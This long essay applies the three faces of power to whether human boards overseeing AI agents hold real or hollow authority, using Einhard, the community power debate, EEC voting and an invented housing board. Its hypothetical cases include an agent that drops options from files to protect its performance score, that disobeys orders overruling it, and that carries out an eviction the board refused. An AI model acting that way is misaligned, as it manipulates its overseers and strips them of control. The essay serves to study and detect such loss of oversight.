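# The three faces of power and the detection of hollow human authority over AI

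## Formal authority, actual power and the question of who rules

The three faces of power are three accounts of how to find out who governs. Political scientists and sociologists developed them between the 1950s and the 1970s while arguing about American cities, where mayors and councils held office but some scholars suspected that other people made the decisions. A similar suspicion now arises about artificial intelligence. A person may own an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal), give it instructions and approve its work, yet have little effect on what happens.

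Formal authority is the recognised right to decide or command, under law, ownership or an organisation's rules. An outsider can usually tell who holds it from a document such as a charter or a share register. Power here means an effect on outcomes, which such documents do not record. Those who hold formal authority usually have power too, because people tend to obey whoever has the right to command. Authority is hollow, or ceremonial, when its holder keeps the title but someone or something else determines the outcomes that the title covers.

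The Frankish courtier Einhard opens *The Life of Charlemagne* with a famous description of kings who held formal authority without actual power. They were the last of the Merovingians, whose line ended when Childeric III lost the throne in the middle of the eighth century. These kings had their title, their long hair and beard, and one country estate with a small income. For anything more they depended on the Mayor of the Palace, the chief officer of the court, who planned and carried out all the business of government at home and abroad. The king still received ambassadors in person and answered them as if on his own responsibility, but others had suggested or imposed his words. An ambassador could therefore have recorded every answer accurately without learning who had made the decisions.

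Einhard had reasons to tell the story this way. He owed his upbringing to Charlemagne, whose father Pepin was the mayor who took Childeric's throne. Brittain (2025), who writes on medieval history, argues that a feeble king and a patriotic mayor made a more comfortable story than a coup, and adds that papal accounts from the 750s do not record the papal approval Einhard reported. The kings may have had more power than he suggested. Anyone who calls an office hollow may benefit if others believe it, so the claim needs better evidence than that person's word.

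### Why the question arises for AI

Many proposals for living alongside advanced AI give humans ownership, votes and vetoes, and give AI agents the work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate. Only acts that carry the certificate bind the corporation, and the manager can grant limited permissions to other AI systems at its discretion. The main aim is to let the law establish which AI did what and which human answers for it. Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that people would slowly lose control of such an economy by arguing that humans would keep the vote and the power to regulate. Some scholars, including Salib and Goldstein, would also give AI agents legal rights and duties of their own. *Superintelligence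 and Law* (2026) discusses that idea and warns that "legal disempowerment" could come about even if no legislature ever adopts it, as law and AI agents gradually reshape each other.

Critics doubt that rights of this kind would do much once AI systems did the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks cannot ignore them for long. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Deliberate steering then weakens too, because a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, a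 situation the paper compares to that of states living on oil revenue. Competition pushes each firm and government to hand over more, and a loss in one domain spreads to others, as when companies use economic power to influence policy. None of this requires an AI system to seize anything or disobey anyone. In the milder of the paper's scenarios, humans "nominally maintain sovereignty" and politicians still ostensibly decide, but they ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

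On ownership, their review of earlier work cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison seems loose, because the aristocrats owned land while other people owned the factories, whereas the owner of an A-corp would own the equivalent of the factory. The example does show that a legally secure claim to what was once the main asset can lose most of its political weight even if the claim itself stays intact.

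*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume technological progress continues without interruption while human institutions erode around it. This is a fair objection to the forecast for civilisation as a whole, but it does not refute the smaller claim that a right can outlast the control it used to confer. Events in a single office could confirm that claim within a year or two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the possibility in terms close to the definition of hollow authority above, saying that formal authority could persist "while effective influence disappeared". It defines influence as a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It also notes that people delegate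 decisions all the time and keep the means to change the objectives, the rules and the delegation itself. Handing over a task is therefore poor evidence that anyone has lost control of it.

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect and measure disempowerment, but concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against. One indicator they suggest is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This fraction would be useful to know, but measuring it requires a rule for deciding who primarily made a decision when an AI system recommended it and a director signed it. Political scientists once spent about twenty years on a similar question.

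### How the community power debate began

In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published *Community Power Structure*, a study of Atlanta. As Domhoff (2007) describes in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, Hunter asked knowledgeable people in the city who they thought was powerful, then interviewed the people they named, partly about policy issues they had been involved in. He used the answers to map the networks among them and concluded that a small elite ran the city. Most political scientists found this implausible in a country with competing parties, a free press and the right to organise. Three years later, in *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills used different evidence to make a similar claim about the whole United States. He showed that the people at the top of the big corporations held a disproportionate share of private wealth and of senior posts in the executive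 branch.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist who would soon publish his own study of New Haven, Connecticut, attacked both books in 1958. He complained that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously examined "an array of specific cases" to test the main hypothesis. A reputation for power is evidence of what people believe, and Hunter's informants might have been repeating the newspapers. His critics also thought his questions were too general to be useful. They named his procedure the "reputational" method, a label that Domhoff considers a deliberate put-down. Against Mills, they argued that people in important posts do not necessarily take the important decisions. Such people might be figureheads, as the Merovingian kings were, and Dahl thought this was true of the few business leaders in New Haven's urban renewal programme.

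Domhoff has sided with Hunter for decades, which is a reason to read his account with some caution, but the later evidence he collects is not trivial. Dozens of researchers repeated Hunter's method in other cities, and their informants usually put big businessmen and corporate lawyers at the centre of power. Two studies that compared American with foreign cities found business leaders less prominent abroad, which suggests that informants weren't just giving a stock answer. The political scientist Clarence Stone later studied Atlanta again using different methods, including the study of actual decisions that Dahl's side had demanded. On Domhoff's reading, Stone's conclusions were close to Hunter's.

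The agreement between methods is probably the best argument for Hunter, and it also shows how far Dahl was right. Interviews alone can't show whether a reputation for power is accurate or just gossip, so it has some value as evidence only once somebody has checked it against a record of decisions.

### The three faces, and earlier uses of them for AI

In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin identifies three landmarks in the debate over power: Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), the article "Two Faces of Power" by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), and *Power: A Radical View* by the social theorist Steven Lukes (1974). The first face of power, associated with Dahl, is prevailing over others in an open disagreement about a decision. The second, from Bachrach and Baratz, is controlling which issues and options come up for decision. The third, from Lukes, is getting others to comply by shaping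 what they believe and want.

In a 2025 preface published in Circus Bazaar magazine, Lukes orders the three faces of power by how hard they are to see. The first is overt. The second is covert, but an investigator can uncover it. The third cannot be observed directly, which makes it awkward for social scientists who want evidence. He also insists that the three blend into each other, since censorship can teach people to censor themselves, and in time they may come to believe in limits they once only obeyed.

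Baldwin argues that the participants in the debate over the three faces of power disagreed mainly about methods and about what should count as a sign of power in practice, and much less about the abstract concept. The three faces should therefore not be read as rival definitions. Dahl himself wrote that one could, with perseverance, define thousands of types of influence. The debate's focus on signs and methods is useful for finding out whether an office is hollow, because an investigator needs both.

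Several writers have already applied the three faces to AI. In the earliest work discussed here, *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu distinguishes three levels of AI power, "roughly mapping" onto Lukes's dimensions. AI may displace people's everyday decisions; it may change the course of a society's development, and with it people's rights, values and aspirations; and it may threaten humanity's existence. The match is very rough, because Liu's levels rise with the size of the stakes, whereas a landlord could exercise all three of Lukes's dimensions over a single tenant.

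Most later work is about what people do to other people with AI. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites Lukes in classifying the power that AI systems offer governments and companies as instrumental, structural and discursive. Bahrami (2025) uses the three faces to describe how influential groups could use AI to spread dominant narratives, and holds that AI is not itself an agent. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), which cites both Dahl and Liu, leaves more room for the idea that AI systems might exercise power as well as serve those who do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and counts AI as a centre of power beside the state, enterprises and the people. It describes AI's influence as clearest in what passes for fact and how people interpret it, and lists agenda-setting and the selection of evidence for policy among the effects.

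Two works from 2026 deal more directly with the relation between an AI system and the person it serves. Tumin and Edelmann (2026), in *AI Power at Tempo*, propose a fourth face, "pre-emptive power", which they locate in the systems that determine, before anyone formally decides, what people see, what gets priority, where work flows and what happens by default. Much of this looks like the second face working faster and on a larger scale, so it may not need to be counted separately. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system and relies on it more with use. The model includes the first two faces but leaves out changes in what the person wants, which belong to the third.

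### An invented housing board

In a hypothetical city, a housing board has the legal authority to decide who gets a public flat, which buildings the city repairs first and what happens to tenants who fall behind on rent. The board's AI agent handles 10,000 of these matters a year. It settles 9,000 itself under the board's delegation rules and brings the other 1,000 to the board, each with a recommendation. The board accepts 970 recommendations and rejects 30.

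The approval rate, the share of the agent's proposals that the humans in charge accept, is 97 per cent. Of all the year's matters, the board looks at one in ten and departs from the agent on three in a thousand.

On paper, the board has complete authority. It may overrule the agent, rewrite the delegated rules or remove the agent altogether. Anyone who judged power by position, as Mills did, would conclude that the board governs, because its members hold every seat. Hunter's method would mean asking the city's builders, clerks and tenants' associations who matters in housing. Some would name the chair, whom they have seen on the local news. Others might name the agent, because they receive its letters. Dahl's complaint applies to both answers.

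The figures fit at least two different boards. Members of the first argued for months over the delegated rules and know them well. Most of what reaches them is routine, and their 30 refusals are cases where they saw something the rules had missed. If they decided next spring to put families with small children first, the following year's 9,000 settlements would be different. Members of the second board inherited the rules and have never read them through. They work from the agent's summaries of matters it has selected, and their 30 refusals concern the colour of front doors. Both boards would publish the same figures, so a tenant could not tell from the annual report which one she lived under.

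## The first face: who prevails when humans and AI disagree

The two housing boards publish identical figures, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Robert Dahl faced the same problem when studying city politics. He advised finding decisions on which the supposed rulers and other people wanted different things, and seeing who got their way.

He had a good reason to insist on this. Dahl's *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) begins with the common belief that "they" run things, where "they" may be the bankers, the old families or a party boss. If the mayor and council turn out not to rule, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group doesn't rule either, the believer can say there is another behind it. Dahl compared this to an infinite regress and complained that such a theory is "virtually impossible to disprove".

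Worries about AI can take the same form. Someone who believes that the agent runs the housing board can explain away a year of refusals by saying that the agent meant to lose those cases. If the members wrote the delegation rules themselves, the believer can say that an earlier AI system may have given them the ideas. Either explanation might be true of a particular board, but someone who would offer one whatever the files showed is no longer making a claim about this board. Dahl's demand also applies to an official who maintains that people remain in charge. The official should be able to describe records that would prove otherwise, and "the board can always refuse" doesn't describe any.

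### Dahl's measure of power

A year earlier Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), had worked out what such records would need to show. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because American drivers keep to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, since most of them would otherwise have gone straight on. So A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do".

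Dahl turned this into arithmetic. Let p1 be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A does a certain thing, and p2 the probability of the same response when A does not do it. The amount of A's power is the difference:

M = p1 − p2

The letter M comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. In one of Dahl's examples, the US Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for the increase on national television, and 0.1 without the appeal. M is the difference, 0.3. In another, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

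M can also fall below zero. Dahl's example is a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn. The son, who would otherwise have stayed in, always goes swimming when asked. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, notes that this negative power is still usable, because a father who knows how his son will react can ask for the opposite of what he wants. A housing board that habitually voted against its agent would therefore gain no independence by doing so.

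Each value of M belongs to one kind of act and one kind of response. Dahl thought that saying A has power over B was hardly worthwhile without also giving the resources A draws on, the means A uses, the responses A can bring about and how much A changes their probability. He also doubted that anyone could combine these into a single score. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Asking whether he or the police had more power makes no sense until someone decides that the two kinds of response are comparable, and that decision can be based only on the purpose of the inquiry.

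For A to have power over B, A's act must also come before B's response, and there must be some connection between A and B. If a board member never opens the agent's recommendations and nobody tells her what is in them, the agent has no power over her through them, however often her votes match.

Dahl uses the example of the XYZ Corporation to show why timing matters. Its president announces new policies, and the top officials comply at once. But the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand. The president appears to run the company if the record begins with the announcements, but the head of sales appears to run it if the record begins a week earlier.

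This evidence is only suggestive, though, because Dahl doesn't mention how many of the sales chief's ideas the president turned down. If the president adopts one suggestion in twenty, choosing among them is a large part of running the company, even though every policy originates with the sales chief. If the president adopts all of them, announcing them is a formality. To estimate M, an investigator needs the rejected proposals as well as the accepted ones, and companies rarely keep good records of the rejected ones.

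Dahl wished for a full record of when each top Soviet leader had revealed his position on each issue, and thought it would show a great deal about who was in charge. An office that uses AI agents could easily keep part of such a record, because software can log when an agent wrote a recommendation, when a member opened it and what the member did next. The log would not show what the member thought before reading the recommendation.

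### The 1958 test and the study of New Haven

The 1958 article set three conditions for testing whether a ruling elite exists. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. There must be a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences differ from those of any plausible rival group. And it must regularly get its way in those decisions.

The most important part of the test is that preferences must conflict. When everybody wants the same outcome, it will come about whoever rules, so unanimous decisions are no evidence of who has power. Dahl's critics later objected to this requirement because an elite that nobody dares to oppose would leave no conflicts to count. It is still hard to fault as a rule about evidence, since anyone who claims that a group prevails over others should be able to point to times when the others wanted something else.

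Dahl's own large study, *Who Governs?*, examined New Haven, a city where wealth was concentrated enough to make rule by the rich plausible. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real estate. Most were corporations, and Yale University was among the biggest. But nearly every adult could vote, and the city generally counted the votes honestly. Dahl wanted to know which of these resources gave people influence over what the city did.

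He looked at three kinds of decision: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' choice of candidates. In each he tried to establish who had successfully initiated or vetoed proposals, which he called direct influence. Baldwin points out that this was one of six working measures of influence in the book, although critics wrote as if it were the only one. The study also drew on interviews with fifty prominent citizens who had been heavily involved in the decisions.

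Only a few people in New Haven had much direct influence, and they were largely different people in each area. Dahl contrasted this with the city before 1840, when one small circle of old families held the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. By the 1950s, a person with plenty of one of these advantages often had little of another. Ordinary voters had some indirect influence, because elected leaders tried to anticipate what voters would accept. Before 1953, separate sets of leaders mostly kept to their own areas, but later Mayor Richard Lee was at the centre of a broad coalition.

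Dahl considered and rejected the rival theory that leading businessmen secretly settled policy among themselves. He observed that scholars who had reported such a group in other cities seemed to have found it without great trouble. In New Haven, none of the fifty citizens hinted at a cabal, and several years of investigation turned up no clue. This argument is reasonable but somewhat inconsistent with his attack on Hunter, because the citizens' silence is evidence about what insiders believe, the sort of evidence he had found inadequate in Atlanta. The reconstructed decisions are the stronger part of his case.

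Domhoff complains that the pluralists, Dahl's side of the debate, held up this "decisional method" as the gold standard. He objects that one can seldom tell who won a decision without archives or later revelations, because politicians routinely claim credit and conceal what they did. He then re-examined New Haven using new interviews, documents that Dahl had not been able to see, and Dahl's own interviews, which Dahl lent him in 1975. He concluded that landowners and their allies, who wanted to raise property values, had dominated there as in other American cities. After reading the papers of Mayor Lee and his chief aide, which became available decades later, he became convinced that Yale had done even more than he had thought to bring federal money to the city.

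The dispute about New Haven has never quite ended, but Domhoff's objection applies mostly to the records Dahl had, not to the logic of his test. Domhoff himself used better records of decisions to argue against Dahl.

Dahl also wrote in *Who Governs?* that because most people in New Haven believed in democracy, leaders often surrounded their influence with "democratic ceremonials", and he thought that these had some effect on who held influence. Hollow human authority over AI may therefore have a small effect too, and its size needs to be measured case by case.

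### A vote that could not change the result

Sometimes the rules alone, without any study of decisions, show that a right to take part carries no power. The best-known case comes from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, its six member states voted in a Council of Ministers where Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. On most matters a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

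Under this rule, Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. Every other country had an even number of votes, so that could never happen.

Luxembourg's minister would still often have been on the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, count 64 ways six countries can split between yes and no. Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 of them, purely by luck, while France is on the winning side in 42 and Belgium in 38. To remove the effect of luck, L. S. Penrose, who began the scientific study of voting power in the 1940s, proposed doubling the proportion of successes and subtracting one. This gives France 5/16, Belgium 3/16 and Luxembourg zero. If every country voted at random, the result would also be the probability that a country could reverse the outcome by changing its own vote.

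Felsenthal and Machover explain the measure with a bet. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters. A country offers to sell the investor its vote. France's vote would be worth up to £312,500, Belgium's up to £187,500, and Luxembourg's nothing.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that the textbook story leaves out a good deal. The plain 12-vote rule applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. Otherwise at least four of the six states also had to agree. Under that rule Luxembourg could decide the outcome in one situation, when Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state to join them. Luxembourg also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled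 their position by majority and then cast their five votes as a bloc, Luxembourg would have had as much voting power as either partner, 3/16 on Penrose's measure. And when France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, helped to broker the compromise that ended the crisis. Luxembourg's single vote still had no power under the plain rule, but an actor without power under one rule may have power under another, or through channels that voting rules don't capture.

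A committee of humans and AIs could have a seat like Luxembourg's. The minutes wouldn't show this, because the human in that seat would often vote with the winning side. Anyone who has the rules can check for it before the first meeting by looking for a combination of other votes in which the human's vote changes the result. The invented housing board passes this check, since no recommendation among its 1,000 files takes effect if the board refuses it. The remaining question is whether the board uses its votes to get anything the agent wouldn't have given it anyway.

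### Counting the conflicts

Dahl never proposed a test of human authority over AI, but we can infer one fairly directly from his conditions, with one addition. In New Haven, people who disagreed about a school or a motorway generally said so in public. But a board member who reads the agent's recommendation before thinking about the file may never form a different view, so the record will show no conflict even if she would have decided the other way on her own.

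So before they see the recommendation, the members should write down what they would decide. The city then looks only at the files where the members' first view differs from the agent's advice. In the invented example, most members initially disagree with the agent on 120 of the 1,000 files. After reading the recommendation and discussing each file, they adopt the agent's view on 90 and keep their own on 30.

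| | Board accepts the recommendation | Board rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' first view agreed with the agent | 880 | 0 | 880 |
| Members' first view differed | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is still 97 per cent, but 880 of the 970 approvals come from files on which nobody disagreed. Only the 120 files with a disagreement can show who prevails, and the agent prevails in 90 of them, or 75 per cent.

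A different board could publish the same approval rate even if it disagreed with the agent on only 32 files and won 30 of those disagreements. The agent would then have won two of the 32 conflicts, about 6 per cent. Readers can't tell from the 30 refusals how many conflicts the humans lost.

Dahl's other conditions also apply. The human side has to be a definite group, and the voting members are the obvious choice, because also counting the clerks who maintain the software might credit "the humans" with victories that the board had no part in. The sample has to be fair and the decisions important. If the 30 files on which the members held firm are about the colour of front doors, and the 90 on which they gave way are about evictions, a 75 per cent win rate badly understates the agent's power. The city would do better to publish separate counts for each kind of decision, as Dahl kept schools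 apart from redevelopment. The sample is also small enough that, even if the 120 conflicts are typical of this board, the agent's long-run win rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 67 and 82 per cent.

The main difficulty is deciding what a changed vote means. Suppose a member first votes to refuse a flat, then learns from the agent's recommendation that she overlooked a doctor's letter. The agent has prevailed by doing what the city pays for. If she changes her vote because disagreeing means filling in a long form, the agent has prevailed in a way that should worry the tenants. Both cases count as one win for the agent. The win rate shows whose first view became the decision, but someone has to read a sample of the 90 files to find out why. Asking members to write a sentence about why they changed their votes would help, although people are often poor judges of their own reasons.

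Writing down a first view may make people stick to it, which would make the board look more independent during the test than it usually is. The city could check by using the procedure on a random half of the files and comparing the refusal rates. If members reject 5 per cent of recommendations when they write down a view first and 1 per cent when they don't, the procedure is producing some of the independence it was meant to measure. That would spoil the measurement but might be a good reason to keep the procedure.

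### How the agent and the board can both have power

Dahl's M offers a second way to look at the same board. Take files that the members considered too close to call before they saw any advice. The board grants 92 per cent of these when the agent advises it to grant and 22 per cent when the agent advises it to refuse. The agent's power over the board's vote on such files is 0.92 − 0.22 = 0.70. (Dahl limited his own definition to relations among people, but the subtraction works the same way whoever gives the advice.)

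This figure is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of files are otherwise alike. In the case of Jones, Dahl was careful to assume that nothing else relevant had changed. If the agent tends to recommend grants for needier families, the board might have favoured them anyway, and part of the 0.70 would reflect their need rather than the agent's advice. The surest remedy is to take closed cases with the names removed, attach each kind of recommendation at random and ask the members to decide them afresh. Because the cases are closed, the experiment does not put any tenant's home at risk.

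The board's 0.70 also departs slightly from Dahl's formula, which compares acting with not acting, because the agent makes a recommendation on every file. Dahl had the same problem when he considered how to rank 34 US senators by their influence, because a roll-call vote is either for a bill or against it. (Votes were also flawed evidence because a senator who merely guessed the majority's choice and joined it would score as high as a leader.) His solution was to add two effects: how much a bill's chances rise when a senator works for it instead of doing nothing, and how much they fall when he works against it instead. The chance of passing when the senator does nothing cancels out, which leaves the difference between the bill's chances with his support and with his opposition. The 0.70 is this kind of difference. To learn whether the agent mainly talks members into grants or out of them,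 the city would have to send the board some files with no recommendation.

In the other direction, the agent carries out a final order from the board 99 per cent of the time. Without an order from the board, it takes the same step in only 2 per cent of comparable cases. The board's power over the agent's conduct is therefore 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97.

Each of them can have so much power over the other because Dahl's measure, M, doesn't treat power as a fixed quantity that the two must share. Riker explains how it differs from measures that do. One of these, an index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, measures each voter's chance of settling the outcome, and the voters' shares always add up to one. Dahl's M measures the effect of one party on another, and its values don't have to add up to a fixed total. Riker imagines three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no influence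 over each other. Each has a third of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but all the values of M are zero.

M can also be high in both directions, because the two values concern different responses. The agent's 0.70 is about how the board votes, and the board's 0.97 is about what the agent does after the vote. For the same reason, the board's higher value doesn't show that it is the stronger party.

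The two figures can be multiplied, however, if the agent's advice affects what happens only through the board's order. When the agent advises a grant, the board orders one with probability 0.92 and the agent obeys with probability 0.99. Adding the few cases in which the agent would act without an order gives a probability of about 0.91 that the family gets the flat. When the agent advises a refusal, the same calculation gives about 0.23. The difference is 0.68, which is 0.70 multiplied by 0.97. The agent's obedience therefore passes on almost all the influence of its advice, and a less obedient agent would have less effect on outcomes through its recommendations.

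For this reason, an AI system's perfect compliance is weak evidence that people are deciding anything. The president of the XYZ Corporation also had perfect compliance. The 0.97 does mean that the board's orders take effect, so if the members began to reach their own conclusions, the flats would go to different families. A board whose agent ignored it could not change the outcome this way. The first board needs time, information and perhaps a rule about writing down its views, while the second needs control over its software.

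Even the 0.97 needs the same scrutiny as the approval rate. If the board issued 1,000 orders and the agent failed to carry out ten, its overall failure rate would be only 1%. But if all ten failures were among the 30 orders in which the board had overruled the agent, it would be obeying only two thirds of the orders it had advised against. The city would have to count those 30 separately to find out.

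## The second face: who controls what comes up for decision

Counting disagreements can show who prevails, but only on the options that reach the people deciding. On the invented housing board, members write down a first view before they read the agent's recommendation, but they base that view on a file the agent prepared. Suppose a disabled tenant asks for a lift, and the agent's file offers the choice of installing one or refusing but leaves out an empty ground-floor flat in the same building. Perhaps no member will think of the flat, and the record will show that the board considered the request and agreed with the agent.

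Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised this kind of objection to Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They agreed with his side's criticisms of Hunter and Mills, but denied that studying decisions was enough to show who governs a city, because such a study assumes that the important matters come up for decision. A group that can confine public business to "safe" issues doesn't need to win disputes over unsafe ones. It still takes part in politics, but only by upholding values and procedures that keep certain questions out of public view. Outsiders can sometimes see this happen, as in the fights in Congress over whether to end a debate, but when it works best, an investigator can't connect it with any particular decision.

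Dahl and his critics Bachrach and Baratz disagreed about the power of New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents that advised on urban renewal. The commission never vetoed a proposal by Mayor Lee, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. Wolfinger (1971), who had watched Lee at work, answered in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that Dahl had plenty of other evidence, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven saw the commission as controlled by the mayor. On a measure based on federal grants, the city's renewal programme came to about $790 per resident in 1966, against an average of $54 for all cities, so any limits the commission placed on Lee still allowed a large programme. But the programme may have been large because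 it suited the commission's members, and its size doesn't show what else Lee might have proposed.

### How issues stay off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It describes how an organisation's rules, habits and accepted values make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. A council that hears the public only on weekday mornings will hear more from retired people than from nurses, whether or not anyone planned it.

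A nondecision here is the suppression or sidelining of an issue or option before anyone formally decides on it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz 1963) distinguishes this from deciding to do nothing. A council that debates a rent freeze and votes it down has made a decision. If tenants never ask for a freeze because they know how the council would treat them, they still have a grievance, but the council has made no decision about it.

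Bachrach and Baratz take their example from a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators had grievances, but rural values dominated the town, most of its leaders were not professionals, and by tradition it settled all its business by unanimous vote. The administrators kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz accept that keeping quiet was itself a choice, but nobody else had made any decision about the grievances. It was hard but possible to get an issue onto the town's agenda. Wolfinger points out that the same study describes a Community Club that got the village board to act on other matters. Once a proposal had enough support, the board gave way to avoid facing rival candidates at the next election.

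Jordan-Zachery's encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* lists several ways of keeping an issue off the agenda. People may use force, threaten sanctions, or rely on norms, routines, procedures and myths. The weaker party may also anticipate a hostile reaction and never make the demand. Some effects are indirect. If A persuades B to do one thing, C may find it much harder to persuade B to do another, even though A and C never meet. In this way, an agent could keep damp off the housing board's agenda by filling its meetings with items about rent arrears, without excluding a single complaint about damp.

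By 1970 the concept of a nondecision had grown very broad. Wolfinger quotes Bachrach and Baratz's book *Power and Poverty*, which newly defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. He objects that this seems to count every victory as a nondecision. The book's examples from its Baltimore study included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. Wolfinger's objection seems right and is a good reason to keep to the narrower meaning.

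Even the narrower meaning covers two different situations. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions that somebody brings about by covert control from those that result from a general mobilization of bias. With an AI agent, the difference would affect what the city needs to repair. An agent might drop the ground-floor flat because moving tenants lowers its performance score. Or the flat might be missing because the city's database, which is older than the agent, doesn't record which floor a flat is on. The tenant loses the same option either way, but replacing the agent would help only in the first case. (Wolfinger also complained that much of the evidence on nondecisions is unobtainable, a problem that Matthew Crenson later tried to get round by comparing how cities treated air pollution.)

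### What Bachrach and Baratz meant by power

Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition of power makes it hard to count agenda control as a kind of power, although people usually do.

They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped for an unarmed one. The two men wanted the same thing and the gun made no difference, so the sentry exercised no power. A second man ignores the order, tries to break through the gate and dies. The sentry used force on him but had no power over him, because the man never complied. A third man wants to die but can't bring himself to take his own life, so he deliberately walks on and the sentry shoots him. They argue that the victim had the power in this case, because the sentry would have faced dishonour and prison if he had failed to fire.

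They derive three conditions for power from such cases. A and B must disagree about values or what to do. B must comply. And B must comply because he fears that A will otherwise take away something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. B also has to understand the threat, so a sentry who shouts at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment.

Dahl's measure gives a different result for the soldier. He stops when given the order and would have walked on without it, so M is close to one. Dahl asks only whether A's act changed what B did, whereas Bachrach and Baratz also ask why B went along.

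They use other terms when people comply for other reasons, and illustrate them with white residents of a Southern town that a federal court has ordered to desegregate. Officials who obey because they fear prosecution respond to power. Moderates who find the ruling or the court's procedure reasonable respond to authority. Others think the ruling unreasonable but follow the people they look up to, which is influence. Most residents conform without noticing that they have changed their position, which is manipulation. An official who defies the court and goes to jail experiences force. The right-hand column below applies the same distinctions to the invented housing board.

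| Term | Why the other party goes along | A possible case at the housing board |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fear of a sanction | A member approves because refusals will count against her at reappointment |
| Authority | The demand seems reasonable by her own values | She approves because she finds the agent's reasons good |
| Influence | Neither fear nor reasons, but respect, for example | She approves because the colleagues she admires trust the agent |
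| Manipulation | She doesn't realise that anyone is steering her | She chooses between two options, unaware that the agent removed a third |
| Force | She doesn't go along | The agent carries out an eviction that the board refused |

"Authority" here follows the usage of Bachrach and Baratz, who explicitly reject equating it with formal authority. In their view, a policeman's badge and gun give him no authority over someone who sees no good reason for his order. They call authority "false" when B believes that A could give good reasons but A could not. A fair example would be an agent's recommendation that comes with a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the agent reached it.

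An agent that leaves an option out of a file threatens nobody, so on the strict definition it has no power over the board, even if it determines every result. The omission may be manipulation, but Bachrach and Baratz describe a manipulator as seeking to disguise the demand, and an agent that drops options because the form has room for only two isn't disguising anything. In the text of their 1963 article, manipulation also requires a conflict of values, but in the summary table it doesn't. If a conflict is required, hiding an option that the board would have disliked anyway might not count. When the agent openly explains why it shortened the list and the members follow its advice, authority or influence is the better word.

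A sanction may exist without any threat from the agent. If the city investigates every member who overrules a recommendation, members may comply out of fear, but the power then belongs to whoever made that rule. The definition helps identify who is responsible in such a case, but it is less helpful for finding hollow authority, because a board can lose control of outcomes without fearing anyone. The second face is therefore best understood as control over issues and options, with or without a threat.

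### How the order of votes can settle the result

How much can someone gain by controlling an agenda? Suppose a committee of three is choosing between options A, B and C. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to one of the others. The committee votes on two options, then puts the winner against the remaining one.

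| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

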